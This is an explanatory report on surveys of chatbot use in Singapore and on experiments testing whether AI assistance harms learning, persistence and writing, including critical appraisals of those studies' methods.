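In February 2023 an NTU research centre that Tandoc directs surveyed 779 adults online. About 46 per cent had used ChatGPT during the previous month, including nearly 15 per cent who had turned to it more than five times. Use fell steeply with age:

| Age | Used ChatGPT in the past month |
|---|---|
| 21–25 | 68% |
| 26–41 | 52% |
| 42–57 | 34% |
| 58–76 | 7% |

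About 75 per cent of the users agreed that the chatbot was helpful, and about 70 per cent agreed that it saved time. These are opinions, and the survey did not measure whether the users' work had improved. An online survey may also overstate use in the whole population, because it misses people who are rarely online.

The centre surveyed about 1,000 adults in June. The share who had never used ChatGPT had fallen from 58.3 per cent in February to 33.4 per cent, according to NUS's AI website. The February figure conflicts with one Tandoc gave elsewhere. If 46 per cent had used the chatbot in the past month, at most 54 per cent had never used it. The two figures may come from different questions or counting methods, so the growth is probably real but its size is uncertain. By June only 62 per cent of users called ChatGPT helpful. Later users may have been less enthusiastic than early ones or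 had less use for it. In the same survey, 28 per cent thought using it was dishonest and 38 per cent thought it was dangerous.

The closest recent comparison is a survey of 3,713 citizens and permanent residents aged 21 and above, conducted in October and November 2025. VnExpress' *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* reports that 64 per cent said they used AI chatbots. The Institute of Policy Studies at NUS ran the survey, according to Bernama's *Most Singaporeans Turn To AI Chatbots For Tasks, Not Friendship* (2026). About 81 per cent of the users searched for information with chatbots and 61 per cent got help with work or studies. About 22 per cent asked for advice on personal matters, and 10 per cent wanted emotional or mental health support.

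In June 2023 about 67 per cent had tried ChatGPT, while the newer survey asked about current use of any chatbot. Many people who try a program once do not go on using it, so comparing the two figures does not show that use has stood still. CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026) summarised a later report by Google, the state investor Temasek and the consulting firm Bain, which put use at about seven in ten of the working population. That figure leaves out retired people, who are probably less likely to use AI, and Google sells AI products.

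The age pattern may also have changed. AsiaOne's *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026) reported that the youngest adults were the least likely to use AI and more likely to think its impact was negative. A 27-year-old executive assistant told the news site that she avoided using AI to write e-mails because checking and refining the text often took more time than the AI saved. One survey is not enough to establish a reversal, but it is evidence against assuming that young people will always be the keenest users.

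### Essays written with a chatbot

Surveys of use cannot show whether a chatbot weakens its users' thinking. In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues divided 54 students from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with no tools. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, they had 20 minutes for each essay, on questions such as whether people should always think before they speak.

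Each student wrote three essays in separate sessions with the same tool. The researchers recorded the students' brain activity with a cap of electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and calculated how strongly the signals at different electrodes were connected. They also interviewed the students about their essays, and had teachers and an AI program score the texts. In a fourth session, 18 students switched from ChatGPT to no tools, or the reverse, and wrote on topics they had already written about. The four sessions took place over four months.

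Students who wrote without tools had the strongest brain connectivity, and those who used ChatGPT had the weakest. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. When they had to write without it in the fourth session, their connectivity rose, but not to the level of the students who had worked without tools from the start. Connectivity also rose among students who received ChatGPT only in the fourth session, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that using the chatbot simply stops people from thinking.

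The Straits Times published the results in Singapore in July 2025 in an agency report, *Research suggests students who use ChatGPT lack creativity* (2025). By then the researchers had received more than 3,000 e-mails from teachers. The headline is much stronger than the evidence. Kosmyna told Scientific American that the experiment had not shown "dumbness in the brain" and could not establish whether habitual use changes how people think. She added that greater connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficient thinking or an overwhelmed writer.

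In a comment on the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) found more serious problems. They calculated that it needed about 159 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Kosmyna's team also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data. Even if there were no real differences, 1,000 tests with a 5 per cent error rate would give about 50 significant results. The team said they had corrected for this, but not how strictly. They also contradicted themselves about the fourth session, writing in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group, and in another that they did so less accurately.

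The quoting result is the easiest to understand, but it shows little about thinking, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences a program composed. Stanković and colleagues noted that the search engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, so outside help did not by itself harm memory.

Only the fourth session provides evidence about lasting effects, and it is the weakest part of the experiment. It had 18 participants, so a few unusual results could change the averages. No group wrote about a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so nobody can separate the effect of changing tools from the effect of repeating a topic. The experiment gives some support to Tandoc's view that a student who lets a chatbot write the sentences misses the practice, but it did not measure whether anyone became a worse writer.

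### Learning with a chatbot, and then without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured learning more directly in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by giving mathematics students a chatbot for practice and taking it away for a test. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version with instructions meant to protect learning, and a control group had only their notes and textbook.

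During practice, students with the ordinary version earned grades 48 per cent higher than the control group's, and those with the tutor version earned grades 127 per cent higher. In the test without AI, students who had used the ordinary version did 17 per cent worse than the control group. The tutor version largely removed this harm, but its users' advantage in practice did not carry over to the test. A teacher looking only at their practice work would have badly overestimated what they had learned. The students overestimated it too, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

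Because the researchers assigned the groups at random and compared so many students, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the essay experiment. But they tested the students in the same sessions as the practice, so the results show that students learned less from that practice, but not whether they would have caught up a month later or whether years of such practice would do more damage.

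*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. The experiments used a more recent model, GPT-5, and also measured how often people gave up. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, with or without an AI assistant that had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had started with the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for the others.

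That gap was probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who could not solve at least three practice problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment they therefore tested everyone beforehand without AI. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a larger gap, with 76 per cent correct after AI help and 89 per cent without it, and more skipping.

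How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. However, participants chose how to use it. Those who ignored it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, and an unused assistant is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. They were probably more determined or more able to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the short preliminary test did not differ significantly. Similar differences could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

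The experiments lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and participants earned the same pay however many problems they solved. Some may have skipped problems because they had little reason to try once the help was removed. The researchers do not know whether the effect lasts even a few hours, because they tested participants immediately. Liu and colleagues cite one randomised trial, by André Barcaui (2025), that found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework.

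AI can also teach well as a tutor. In *StudentBench* (2026), adults preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, improved as much with AI tutoring as with human tutoring. The researchers had no group that practised alone, so they could not separate the effect of the tutoring from that of doing the problems. They too measured only immediate gains.

The best evidence of changes over years comes from the records of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require them to move things on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. It fell by 27 per cent over eleven quarters among American college students,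 by 31 per cent among high school students and by 9 per cent among middle school students. The researchers found no clear change among fifth graders, who are about 10 or 11, slightly younger than pupils who take the PSLE.

They then looked at a university placement test on the same platform. In supervised tests, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems did not change, but their odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a group that used to get 60 per cent right would now get about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the relative odds rose by 85 per cent. Students using AI whenever they were unsupervised would push the results in opposite directions like this, but a change in the curriculum or in students' ability probably would not.

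This is stronger evidence of a lasting effect than any test taken minutes after practice, but weaker evidence of its cause. The researchers could not see who used AI, and the students whose practice times they measured were not the same as those who took the placement test. The estimated drop in correct answers is based on only 6,698 supervised responses, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 44 per cent.

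All these records concern mathematics. Rismanchian speculated to FutureEd, an American education think tank, that the same thing "might be going on in writing, science, everything". Rismanchian and colleagues describe another 2026 study, in which 20 per cent of 70 undergraduates in a philosophy course relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment. More than half of those who had clearly used AI denied it, so surveys that ask students about their own use may miss much of it. The study measured how much of the work the students did themselves, not how well they could write afterwards without help.
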